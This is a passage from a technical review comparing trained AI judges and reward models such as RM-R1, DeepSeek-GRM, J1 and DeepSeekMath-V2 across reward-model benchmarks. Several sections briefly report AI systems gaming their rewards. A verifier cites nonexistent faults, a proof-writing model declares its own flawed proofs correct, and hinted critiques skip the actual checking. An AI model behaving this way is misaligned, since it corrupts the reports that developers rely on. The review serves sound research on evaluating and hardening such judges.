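At 32B, the elaborate procedure and the plain prompt score about the same on average. The judge that started from a reasoning model is much better at RM-Bench's maths (91.8% against 80.2%) and code (74.1% against 66.8%), but worse on RMB's everyday requests. A model that has learned to solve problems apparently doesn't need to be told to do so. It might still benefit from written criteria on open-ended requests, but the comparison can't show whether it would, because the two judges differ in starting model and training as well as in prompt. At 7B, the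 judge that started from a reasoning model does much worse, averaging 69.2 against 73.9.

RM-R1's lead over other judges is less impressive than it looks. The "up to 4.9%" in the paper's abstract is a relative figure, equal to 3.8 points over GPT-4o. GPT-4o still scores higher on RMB, and INF-ORM scores higher on RewardBench. The prompted models in the main table, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, don't reason at length by default. The appendix adds more models, but no prompted reasoning model such as o1 or the full R1. RM-R1's own results therefore don't show whether a developer could have done as well by prompting a reasoning model.

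### Are the judge's criteria the right ones?

A rubric can only help if it contains the criteria that matter. To measure how often it does, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the same judges with no criteria, criteria they wrote themselves, and criteria written by human experts. Neither the judges nor the experts saw the answers when they wrote their criteria. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, selected to be difficult, and in many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. All figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

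| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges tested did better when they wrote their own criteria first, but usually by only a few points. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained 19. The criteria may not have caused these gains, because judges in the "no criteria" condition gave a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Human criteria added another 22 to 28 points.

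In one of the requests, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria check whether the answer points out the missing rate and asks for it, but the model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so the judge prefers an answer that makes up a 3% rate over one that asks for the rate. The best of five methods for generating criteria recovered 54% of the criteria the experts had listed, and for every method, more than half of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'.

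Good criteria don't guarantee a good verdict either. In one case, a judge had a human-written criterion requiring a complete replacement for a piece of code. It wrote that answer B failed this criterion but still chose B for its better explanation.

RM-R1's 32B judge, in the version trained to write rubrics, got 44.6% on RubricBench, less than the 50% expected from guessing. It did worst on chat (38.9%) and instruction following (31.8%). Learning to write weighted, justified criteria didn't stop the judge from choosing attractive wrong answers. The pairs are adversarial, though, so the score isn't a fair measure of its everyday accuracy.

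In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model write criteria after seeing both answers and the correct preference. They kept the criteria that led to the right verdict, then trained one Qwen3-8B to write such criteria from the request alone and another to judge with them. The pair averaged 70.1 over ten tests, half of them about following instructions, compared with 57.7 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own criteria and 61.7 for the better of RM-R1's two 7B judges. Both OpenRubrics models learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The training improved the judging as well as the criteria, so the 12-point gain over the untrained model can't be credited to better criteria alone.

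### When the judge's own solution is wrong

Writing criteria first can make a judge much less accurate on questions with a definite right answer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that GPT-4o judged 55.6% of JudgeBench pairs correctly without criteria, but only 42.9% with criteria it had written from the question alone. Their judges check each criterion separately and add up the results, so two answers can tie, which may be partly why the score fell below 50%. Still, the result supports using rubrics only for chat, as RM-R1 does.

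The same judge's score rose to 66.8% when it saw eight sample answers, from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while writing its criteria. The samples may have helped because they contained solutions. On PPE's human votes, where there is often no problem to solve, GPT-4o scored slightly lower with criteria written this way than with no criteria (64.7% against 67.1%). But Llama-3.1-405B did not improve on JudgeBench with the same kind of help, so seeing other models' answers isn't always enough.

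Two papers give more direct evidence that a correct solution helps. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports better judging on test questions the judge model can answer correctly than on those it can't. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave 11 open-source judges reference answers from stronger frontier models, and the judges' average accuracy rose whichever model supplied the answers. RM-R1 has to write its own reference answer, so the quality of that answer is limited by how well it can solve the problem.

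A wrong solution hurts more when the judge tends to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the wrong answer. For example, a judge might solve 70% of problems, pick whichever answer matches its solution, and guess if neither does. It would judge 82% of pairs correctly (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5) if its wrong solutions matched the wrong answer 20% of the time, but 73% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5) if they matched 80% of the time.

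Code is also harder to judge this way because two correct programs can look different and the judge can't run either of them. In the time-slot example, a judge that merges touching slots in its own function has a good chance of noticing that the agent's function doesn't. If the judge writes "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", its function will have the same bug as the agent's, and the judge will miss it.

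## How does a judge learn to gain from judging the same work many times?

A judge that misses the bug in the time-slot function might find it on a second attempt if it checks something the first did not. DeepSeek-GRM relies on this idea. For each case, it writes principles, uses them to critique the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. A second run produces different principles, so the judge examines the same work somewhat differently, and a program adds up the scores from the runs. Liu and colleagues, who developed the judge at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, call their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning.

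### Why train a judge to write principles?

In a pilot experiment, GPT-4o judged each test question four times, each time writing principles and using them to score the answers. Liu and colleagues kept the principles that had led to the right verdict, then compared judges that used no principles, judges that wrote their own and judges that used the filtered ones. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

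| Judge | Test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hard chat (RewardBench) | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction following (PPE) | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Hard chat (RewardBench) | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Instruction following (PPE) | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o's own principles did not help it, but the filtered ones did, and the paper gives this as a reason to train a judge to write better principles. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so a principle could survive just by happening to favor the better answer. GPT-4o's gain on hard chat was also only about eight of 456 prompts.

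In a later experiment, GPT-4o judged using unfiltered principles that the finished DeepSeek-GRM had written. It scored 78.1 on hard chat and 58.3 on instruction following, slightly better than with the filtered principles. The unfiltered principles may still have hinted at which answer was better, because DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes the principles.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

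The main version of DeepSeek-GRM starts from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. In the first training stage, called rejective fine-tuning, an older DeepSeek model judged each training example three times. The developers threw out every judgment with a wrong verdict. They also threw out every example that the model got right all three times, because those examples were too easy.

On some examples, the older model rarely or never reached the right verdict, so the developers also ran it once with the right answer in the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. But if the prompt reveals, for example, that the corrected time-slot function is better, the model can assert that the other is faulty without tracing any bookings. Liu and colleagues saw such shortcuts in the hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Even so, leaving out the hinted judgments lowered the judge's average over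 four benchmarks from 68.8 to 68.0, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4.

Gemma learned to imitate the 186,000 judgments that survived, along with over a million general instruction examples. It then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 examples, writing four judgments of each. The reward for a judgment is

r = +1 if the answer labelled as best scores higher than every other answer
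r = −1 otherwise

A tie therefore counts as a mistake. Some training examples contain a single answer to a question with a checkable solution. For these, the judge scores the answer 0 or 1 and receives a reward of +1 if the score matches the label.

This reward depends on one judgment at a time. It doesn't encourage the four judgments to differ or to be right as a group, so any gain from voting is a by-product of training individual judgments. The reward is also the same for scores of 8 and 9 as for scores of 1 and 10, so the judge isn't trained to get the size of the gap right, which matters once a program adds up the scores.

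The developers gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on a strong KL penalty to keep the judge close to its starting point. With weaker penalties, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of request, such as ordinary chat. The two stages took about 35 hours in total on 128 A100 chips, or roughly 4,450 chip-hours.

### Adding up the scores

If judgment j gives answer i the score S_ij, the answer's total after k judgments is

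S_i = S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_ik

and the answer with the highest total wins. The program shuffles the answers before each judgment, so that any preference for a position tends to cancel out.

In one published case, the judge compares two JavaScript functions that generate a number sequence. For the input 3, the last number should be 8. One function gets this right, and the other adds an extra term and produces 11. The last column shows a second model's rating of each judgment.

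| Judgment | Buggy function | Correct function | Rating of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| **Total** | **20** | **27** | |

The first judgment is a tie because its critique criticizes the formulas in both functions, although one of them is correct. The other two judgments criticize only the buggy function, and the two functions' totals are clearly different.

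Adding up the scores also gives a finer scale. A single score can take ten values, the sum of three can take 28 (from 3 to 30), and the sum of 32 can take 289. Two answers that usually get an 8 can end up with different totals if one of them gets a 9 slightly more often.

The drawback is that one extreme judgment can outweigh several moderate ones. Suppose two judgments favor the correct function by 7 to 6, and a third favors the buggy one by 9 to 3. The correct function wins two of the three comparisons but loses on total points, 17 to 21.

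### Discarding weak critiques

The ratings in the table come from what Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model. This scalar reward model, also built on Gemma-2-27B, takes the request, the answers and one judgment, and estimates whether the judgment is correct. It was trained on judgments for which the correct verdict was known, some by the older DeepSeek model and some by DeepSeek-GRM itself. The program keeps the 16 highest-rated of 32 judgments and adds up only the scores in those judgments.

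In the JavaScript case, the tied judgment got by far the lowest rating. Dropping it would change the totals to 12 and 19 and leave the gap at 7, so the rating was sensible but made no difference to the verdict. Dropping the extreme third judgment in the invented example would reverse the result.

### What the votes add

The main results are percentages of correct verdicts, and the average gives each of the four columns equal weight.

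| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 votes and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Scalar reward model, same base | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

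With one judgment, DeepSeek-GRM scores 1.4 points below prompted GPT-4o, and it is still slightly behind with 32 votes. Adding the meta reward model lets it overtake GPT-4o with only eight votes, scoring 72.0, but the paper's tables don't report GPT-4o with more than one vote.

The single judgment in the table is greedy, meaning that the judge always picks the most likely next word. Voting helps only if the judgments differ, so the judge must sometimes pick less likely words, and one judgment sampled this way scores only 67.9 on average. Taking 32 votes adds 3.1 points to that, but two of those points offset the loss from sampling. A developer who already uses greedy judgments would gain 1.1 points by making 32 times as many judgments.

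The meta reward model adds another 1.8 points, and it may do this partly by judging the answers itself, since its input includes the answers as well as the critique. Keeping only the judgment it rates highest gives an average of 71.5, which is higher than the full vote. On PPE Correctness, that one judgment is right 65.2% of the time, against 60.4% for all 32 votes. The table's last row shows that a scalar model from the same base can do better than DeepSeek-GRM on questions with checkable answers.

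Voting didn't help DeepSeek-GRM judge code. On PPE's programming questions, it gets 50.1% right with one judgment, 49.9% with 32 votes and 50.8% with the meta reward model, all about as good as guessing. The scalar model gets 68.8%. Voting can average out random mistakes but can't make up for an ability the judge lacks. If the judge usually gets a pair wrong, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely. Giving the judge a correct reference solution raised its score to 86.6%.

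Liu and colleagues also examined ten of the judge's errors on each benchmark. The principles were mostly sound, and the errors usually came from mistaken critiques, because the judge lacked expert knowledge or failed at tasks such as counting. In one case, a user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer are wrong. One new answer admits that it has no access to live prices, and the other supplies a new table of them. The judge makes price accuracy its leading principle and credits the table with accuracy, though it had no way to check the prices. It still prefers the candid answer, 7 to 5, which is an error according to the benchmark's label.

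ReaLMistake, a benchmark for detecting errors in individual answers, is a more relevant test for a reviewer with a single piece of work. Its measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer scores above a randomly chosen faulty one. On this test, judge training raised the score from 65.8% for Gemma to 72.2% for DeepSeek-GRM, and eight votes raised it further to 74.4%, level with prompted GPT-4o at 74.3%.

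### Which parts of the training matter?

DeepSeek-GRM's average score for one greedy judgment falls from 69.9 to 67.5 without principles. The DeepSeek-GRM paper also calls principles crucial for voting, but the evidence for that is thin, because going from one greedy judgment to eight votes adds 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without.

The gains from the rejective stage and reinforcement learning largely overlap. A version trained only on general instructions scores 66.1. Adding reinforcement learning alone raises the score to 68.7, adding the rejective stage alone raises it to 68.8, and adding both raises it to 69.9. Reinforcement learning may also make voting more useful, since using eight votes instead of one sampled judgment adds 2.7 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 1.5 before.

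Liu and colleagues argue that extra votes can do better than a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27B judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes, and a 671B version scored 88.4 with one. But the larger judge had less training because the developers lacked resources. They gave it 50,000 rejective examples and no reinforcement learning. R1, prompted to judge 300 examples from the same benchmark, scored 84.9.

Newer judges score higher than DeepSeek-GRM. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports an average over five benchmarks of 65.2 for the 16B version of DeepSeek-GRM and 76.9 for a new judge. The new judge was trained on about 30,000 examples, compared with 1.4 million for DeepSeek-GRM. The 16B version starts from a 2024 model, which may explain much of the gap in scores.

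### Checking the reasons as well as the score

DeepSeek later applied repeated judging to mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier, a judge that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale to provide labels. If the verifier's score is s′ and the label is s, the reward is

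1 − |s′ − s|

so a score of 0.5 for a proof that deserves 0 still earns half the reward. As in RLLM, the scores have a fixed meaning.

On its own, this reward has the same weakness as other rewards that depend only on the verdict. The verifier can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it cites a fault that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the score. It learned from mathematicians' grades of such analyses, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model learned only from whether verdicts were right.

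Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade lowers the reward when the verifier invents faults. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave those grades itself, so some of the rise may come from analyses that suit its preferences. Still, unlike the rewards for J1 and RM-R1, this reward depends on the quality of the argument.

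The verifier's repeated judgments also combine differently. A fault that only one judgment in ten detects would barely change a sum of scores, yet one serious fault is enough to invalidate a proof. To label a new proof, the verifier writes many analyses, and the meta-verifier runs several checks on each one that reports a fault. If it confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets 1. The developers discard unclear cases or pass them to a mathematician.

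Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain fault. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one finds it would be 1 − 0.9^8 = 57% with eight analyses and 99.9% with 64. Analyses by one model tend to overlook the same things, so the real figures would be lower. More analyses also produce more false alarms, which makes the confirmation step necessary. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

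The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. When that model had to assess its own proofs, it tended to declare them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it add a self-analysis to each proof, and used the reward

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the grade for the self-analysis. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

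For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in the first round. It then rewrote the best proofs to fix the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians assessed the proofs.

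### Judges inside DeepSeek's general models

DeepSeek also uses generative judges to train its general models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company checks the results of reasoning and agent tasks with rules, and scores general tasks with a generative reward model that applies rubrics specific to each prompt. An experimental variant called Speciale also used DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method. In olympiad tests, Speciale revised each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or ran out of attempts.

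*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses no separate judge for tasks without a simple check. The model in training also scores the attempts, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. This replaces the scalar reward models that DeepSeek used before. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability carries over to judging, making the scores robust and reducing the need for human labels, but it reports no comparison with a separately trained judge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithms at this stage, which suggests that the arrangement has continued.

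When the author and judge are the same model, they are likely to miss the same errors. In the RLLM experiments, a judge built on the same small model as the author gained almost nothing from training, though that model was far weaker than V4.

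## Do small trained judges match large reasoning models that are only prompted?

In 2025, the best small trained judges matched large prompted reasoning models. J1's 32-billion-parameter judge scored slightly higher on average than OpenAI's o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. By March 2026, newer general models were well ahead of the trained judges tested against them, although those judges had only 7 to 16 billion parameters. Results also vary by benchmark, and RewardBench, where trained judges look best, is a poor guide to how they do on others.

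### J1 against R1 and o1-mini

RM-R1 left models such as R1 out of its comparison, but Whitehouse and colleagues included them. In results from July 2025, they compared J1's 70B judge, built on a Llama model, with R1 and o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. One of these, FollowBenchEval, has 205 pairs that test whether a judge notices when an answer breaks one of several constraints. For example, one request is for a one-sentence summary of a dialogue in fewer than 15 words, including the word "stuff". All scores are percentages.

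| Benchmark | J1 70B, trained | DeepSeek-R1, prompted | o1-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.3 | 90.6 | 87.1 |
| PPE, both parts | 69.6 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| RM-Bench | 82.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 60.0 | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| FollowBenchEval, right in both orders | 69.3 | 71.7 | 62.9 |
| **Average** | **75.0** | **78.4** | **72.7** |

R1 beats J1 on four of the five benchmarks. Its lead on FollowBenchEval is only five pairs and could easily be chance, but on JudgeBench it gets 31 more of the 350 pairs right. J1 beats o1-mini on every benchmark except JudgeBench, where it gets 15 fewer pairs right. JudgeBench consists of hard questions with definite answers, so a judge that can solve the question has a large advantage, and both R1 and o1-mini were trained to solve problems.

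R1 has nearly ten times as many parameters as the 70B J1 judge, but the difference in running costs is smaller. R1 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, while J1, a Llama model, uses all 70 billion. Any saving from J1 has to come from shorter judgments and lower memory use.

### Is J1 better when there is no answer to check?

Whitehouse and colleagues suggested that J1 is strongest on tasks without checkable answers. RewardBench, the one benchmark where the 70B judge beats R1, mixes chat and safety tasks with maths and code, which do have checkable answers, so it doesn't test the claim cleanly.

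PPE is a better test because it scores the two kinds of task separately. R1 scores 76.5 to J1's 72.9 on questions with checkable answers, and 68.0 to 66.3 on human votes. J1 trails on both, though by less on the votes. With about 10,200 votes, that 1.7-point gap is probably not due to chance. A weaker form of the claim could still be true, that a trained judge trails R1 by less on open-ended requests than on questions with checkable answers.

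J1's lead on RewardBench may also be inflated, because Meta's researchers used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each judge to keep, and R1 had no such advantage. Chance alone moves a score in this range by about half a point either way. If developers pick the best of ten equally good versions, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.5 times that, or roughly 0.8 points, which is well short of J1's 2.7-point lead. But choosing by benchmark score also favors versions that happen to suit the benchmark's pairs, and that effect can be larger than the effect of chance.

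The ranking of two judges on RewardBench can reverse on human votes. In the table that Liu and colleagues compiled, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model, scores 94.1 on RewardBench, while GPT-4o scores 86.7. On PPE's human votes, the Skywork model scores 56.6, not much better than guessing, and GPT-4o scores 67.1.

### What a newer base model changes

The ICLR 2026 version of J1 changes the result: it claims that its 32B multitask judge outperforms o1-mini, o3 and R1 on some benchmarks.

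| Benchmark | J1 32B, trained | DeepSeek-R1, prompted | o3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.6 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| PPE, both parts | 71.8 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| RM-Bench | 90.3 | 88.6 | 86.1 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 71.4 | 68.9 | 75.7 |
| FollowBenchEval, right in both orders | 77.1 | 71.7 | 66.8 |
| **Average** | **80.8** | **78.4** | **77.4** |

The new judge has less than half as many parameters as the old one, and it beats R1 on four benchmarks and o3 on three. Some of the margins are small. Its lead over R1 is about nine pairs on JudgeBench and 11 on FollowBenchEval. Much of the improvement comes from the new base model, Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length by default and averages 77.3 when it is only prompted.

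The newer judge still doesn't lead on human votes. Its PPE score is the mean of two parts, and it scores 76.8 on questions with checkable answers, so its score on human votes works out to 66.8, against R1's 68.0. The 32B judge has therefore caught up with R1 on checkable questions but is still slightly behind on human votes, the reverse of what Meta's researchers suggested in 2025.

On RewardBench, nearly all of J1's lead over R1 comes from two of the four sections. J1 is 5.9 points ahead on hard chat and 4.1 ahead on safety, but only about a point ahead on ordinary chat and on reasoning. The hard-chat result may be partly due to J1's training data. Many of the hard-chat pairs come from an earlier benchmark called LLMBar, in which the wrong answer often responds to a similar but different request. Meta made most of J1's training pairs the same way, so J1 was trained in the real but narrow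 skill of detecting the kind of flaw this section tests.

Safety scores depend partly on how the judge interprets its prompt. J1's prompt tells it to choose the response that "better follows the user's instructions". Taken literally, this favors helping with a harmful request over refusing it. If o3 received the same prompt, this could help explain why such a capable model scored only 79.8 on safety. J1 uses that prompt too, but its developers could choose the version of J1 that best matched RewardBench's treatment of refusals.

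Not every trained judge does as well as J1. On eleven judging tasks in *J4R* (2025), prompted o3-mini averaged 70.7% and prompted R1 averaged 68.4%. RM-R1's 32B judge, in the version trained from a reasoning model, averaged 51.8% and scored below both prompted models on every task. Two other trained 32B judges, CompassJudger and RISE-Judge, averaged 50.6% and 47.3%.

### Why did R1 do worse in DeepSeek's test?

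Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested the company's own reasoning model, R1, on 300 RewardBench examples. It did worse than a 236B version of their judge, even though that version had learned only by imitating filtered judgments, with no reinforcement learning. They concluded that long chains of thought built for reasoning tasks do not significantly improve a general-purpose judge. R1 scored 84.9 in their test and 90.6 in Meta's, although the benchmark was nominally the same.

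The small sample explains some of this difference, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it, because the margin of error with 300 examples is about four points either way. The 236B judge would still need to lead R1 by several points before the ranking could be trusted.

The scoring method could account for most of the rest. Meta's judges compare two answers and name the better one, so they always have to choose. DeepSeek's judges give each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, and a program breaks ties at random. Suppose R1 gave both answers the same score in 14% of pairs, and would have picked the right answer in 90% of those if forced to choose. Breaking the ties at random would get 50% of them right, which would lower R1's accuracy by 14% × (90 − 50) = 5.6 points.

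A tie rate of 14% is plausible, because J1's 70B judge tied on 13.7% of PPE Correctness pairs when it scored answers separately, even though it could use decimals. On PPE's human votes, the same judge's accuracy was 66.3% when it compared two answers and 50.6% when it scored them separately. The drop was probably smaller for R1 in DeepSeek's test, because DeepSeek's method lets the judge read both answers before it scores them.

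The prompts also differed. The 236B judge had been trained to imitate thousands of judgments in DeepSeek's format, whereas R1 was only given instructions for it. Meta's researchers modeled their prompt on the one DeepSeek used to train R1, which asks the model to think and then answer, so their prompt was closer to what R1 had seen in training.

Sampling may also have lowered R1's score relative to the 236B judge. R1 was the only model in the comparison that sampled its words, while DeepSeek's other models always picked the most likely next word. Sampling lowered the score of DeepSeek's own 27B judge by two points on average over four benchmarks, but it barely changed J1's. On PPE Correctness, J1's 70B judge scored 72.9 without sampling and averaged 72.8 over eight sampled runs. How much sampling lowered R1's score, if at all, is unknown.

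Meta's results partly support DeepSeek's conclusion. On RewardBench, o3 and o1-mini score about the same as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length by default. But on JudgeBench, o3 picks the better response in both presentation orders 75.7% of the time, against 48.6% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which also doesn't reason at length. The two models differ in many other ways, but a 27-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that long reasoning adds little. It seems to add little on RewardBench, where most pairs don't require it, and a lot on hard problems.

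### Newer models against newer judges

The models in these comparisons are now old. In March 2026, *Beyond Length Scaling* reported scores on five benchmarks for a range of trained judges and two newer general models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The best trained judge was Mix-GRM, which starts from Qwen3-8B. It is trained to cover many criteria when the request is open-ended and to solve the problem first when there is a right answer.

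| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 95.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 86.4 |
| Mix-GRM 8B | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, scalar | 93.9 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| FARE 8B | 86.3 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 75.9 |
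| RM-R1 7B, from a chat model | 82.3 | 61.4 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | 76.8 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

Both prompted models score at least seven points higher on average than any trained judge. On RewardBench 2, DeepSeek-V3.2 gets 7.9% wrong and Mix-GRM 22.5%, nearly three times as many. On RM-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash gets 6.2% wrong and Mix-GRM 17.3%. Google has a stronger model of the same generation than Gemini 3 Flash, which belongs to its faster and cheaper line.

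The exception is RMB, where FARE, trained by imitation on 2.5 million examples, beats Gemini 3 Flash by four points and is within a point of DeepSeek-V3.2. But GPT-4 supplied RMB's labels, and people often disagreed with them, so a score above 80 may reflect how closely a judge agrees with GPT-4 more than how often it is right.

Size may explain part of the gap, since the judges in the table have at most 16 billion parameters. The table doesn't include J1's 32B judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues tested on three of the same benchmarks. Its scores of 93.6 on RewardBench, 90.3 on RM-Bench and 71.8 on PPE would put it close to DeepSeek-V3.2 and behind Gemini 3 Flash on all three. That suggests a trained judge of moderate size was still competitive with some prompted models in early 2026, though not with the best.

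However, scores from different papers are an unreliable basis for such a ranking. *RM-R1* reports averages of 73.9 and 69.2 for its two 7B judges over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. For the same judges and benchmarks, the figures in *Beyond Length Scaling* average 75.8 and 75.1. The second judge's average is about six points higher there, roughly the same as the difference between the two tests of R1, and the gap between the two judges shrinks from 4.7 points to 0.7. A lead of two or three points between scores from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one judge is better.

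### Can a small judge be good at everything?

A large general model already has broad knowledge, but a small judge has to acquire much of its skill in training, and training in one subject can weaken its performance in another. In *RM-OPD* (October 2026), Su, Pan and colleagues measured this effect in judges with 7 billion parameters. Training one of them on maths raised its RewardBench maths score from 86.6 to 96.4 but lowered its safety score from 71.9 to 68.9.

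Their solution is to train three specialists by reinforcement learning, one each for maths, code and safety, and then have all three teach a single student. The student writes a judgment, and the specialist for that subject works out how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

a = log q − log p

where q is the specialist's probability for the token and p is the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the figures are 0.1 and 0.4, the signal is −1.39. Unlike a reward for the verdict, this signal can favor one step of an argument and discourage the next.

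The method also corrects for differences in length. Maths judgments are long and made up 63% of the student's tokens, with 22% for code and 15% for safety, so maths would otherwise have dominated the training. Giving the three subjects fixed shares raised accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and barely changed it on maths.

The better of the two students beats RM-R1's 7B judges on all four main benchmarks. On JudgeBench's maths and code questions, for example, it averages 73.1%, compared with 65.0% for the better RM-R1 judge. These averages can't be compared with J1's 71.4% on JudgeBench, because they leave out the knowledge and reasoning questions. The code scores also suggest a set of only 73 pairs. If so, the student's 9.6-point lead on code is a difference of seven pairs.

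Code remains a serious weakness. On RM-Bench's code pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the student scores about 61%, and the seven existing judges that Su and colleagues tested score between 52% and 58%. In many of these pairs, one program contains a small error, like the missing "or equal to" in the time-slot function. A 7B judge would often miss such a bug. The student's training also didn't help much outside the three subjects. On RM-Bench's ordinary chat, the student scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for its untrained base model.

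The student's judgments average about 4,400 tokens, nearly nine times the 500 or so at which most of J1's pairwise judges settle. A small model that writes this much loses part of its cost advantage over a larger model that writes less.

In their main results, Su and colleagues compare the student only with judges of about its own size. It is clearly better than the small judges of 2025, but these results don't show how close it comes to a large prompted model.

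### Which benchmarks can still tell judges apart?

RewardBench can no longer reliably separate the top-scoring judges. In Whitehouse and colleagues' ranking, the six best generative judges score between 92.4 and 93.6, and chance could largely explain the differences. The two prompted models in the March 2026 table score 95.5 and 95.3. At that level, a few wrong or debatable labels can decide the order. RewardBench has also been public since 2024, so its pairs may be in the training data of both judges and general models.

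A weak judge can still score high on RewardBench. In Su and colleagues' tests, RISE-Judge 7B gets 99.3% of RewardBench's maths pairs right, but only 59.8% of RM-Bench's and 54.6% of RewardBench 2's. One likely reason is that people wrote the correct solutions in RewardBench's maths pairs and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a judge can often tell them apart by style. RISE-Judge may have learned to recognize who wrote a solution rather than whether it is right.

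Strong prompted models exceed 90% on both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which leaves little room to rank them. But the small judges in the March 2026 table range from 49% to 80% on RewardBench 2 and from 64% to 83% on RM-Bench, so both tests are still useful to their developers. *Beyond Length Scaling* uses pairwise accuracy throughout, so its RewardBench 2 scores aren't comparable with those from the original four-answer format.

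PPE leaves more room for improvement, since the best score in that table is 76.4. But half of the benchmark consists of votes on which answer people prefer, and no judge can predict every vote when people disagree. The other half, which has checkable answers, is therefore more useful for telling whether a newer judge is more accurate.

JudgeBench looked far from solved in 2025, when o3 judged 75.7% of its answer pairs correctly in both orders. The March 2026 comparison doesn't include JudgeBench, and Su and colleagues use only its maths and code questions, so neither study shows how the general models of 2026 do on the whole test.

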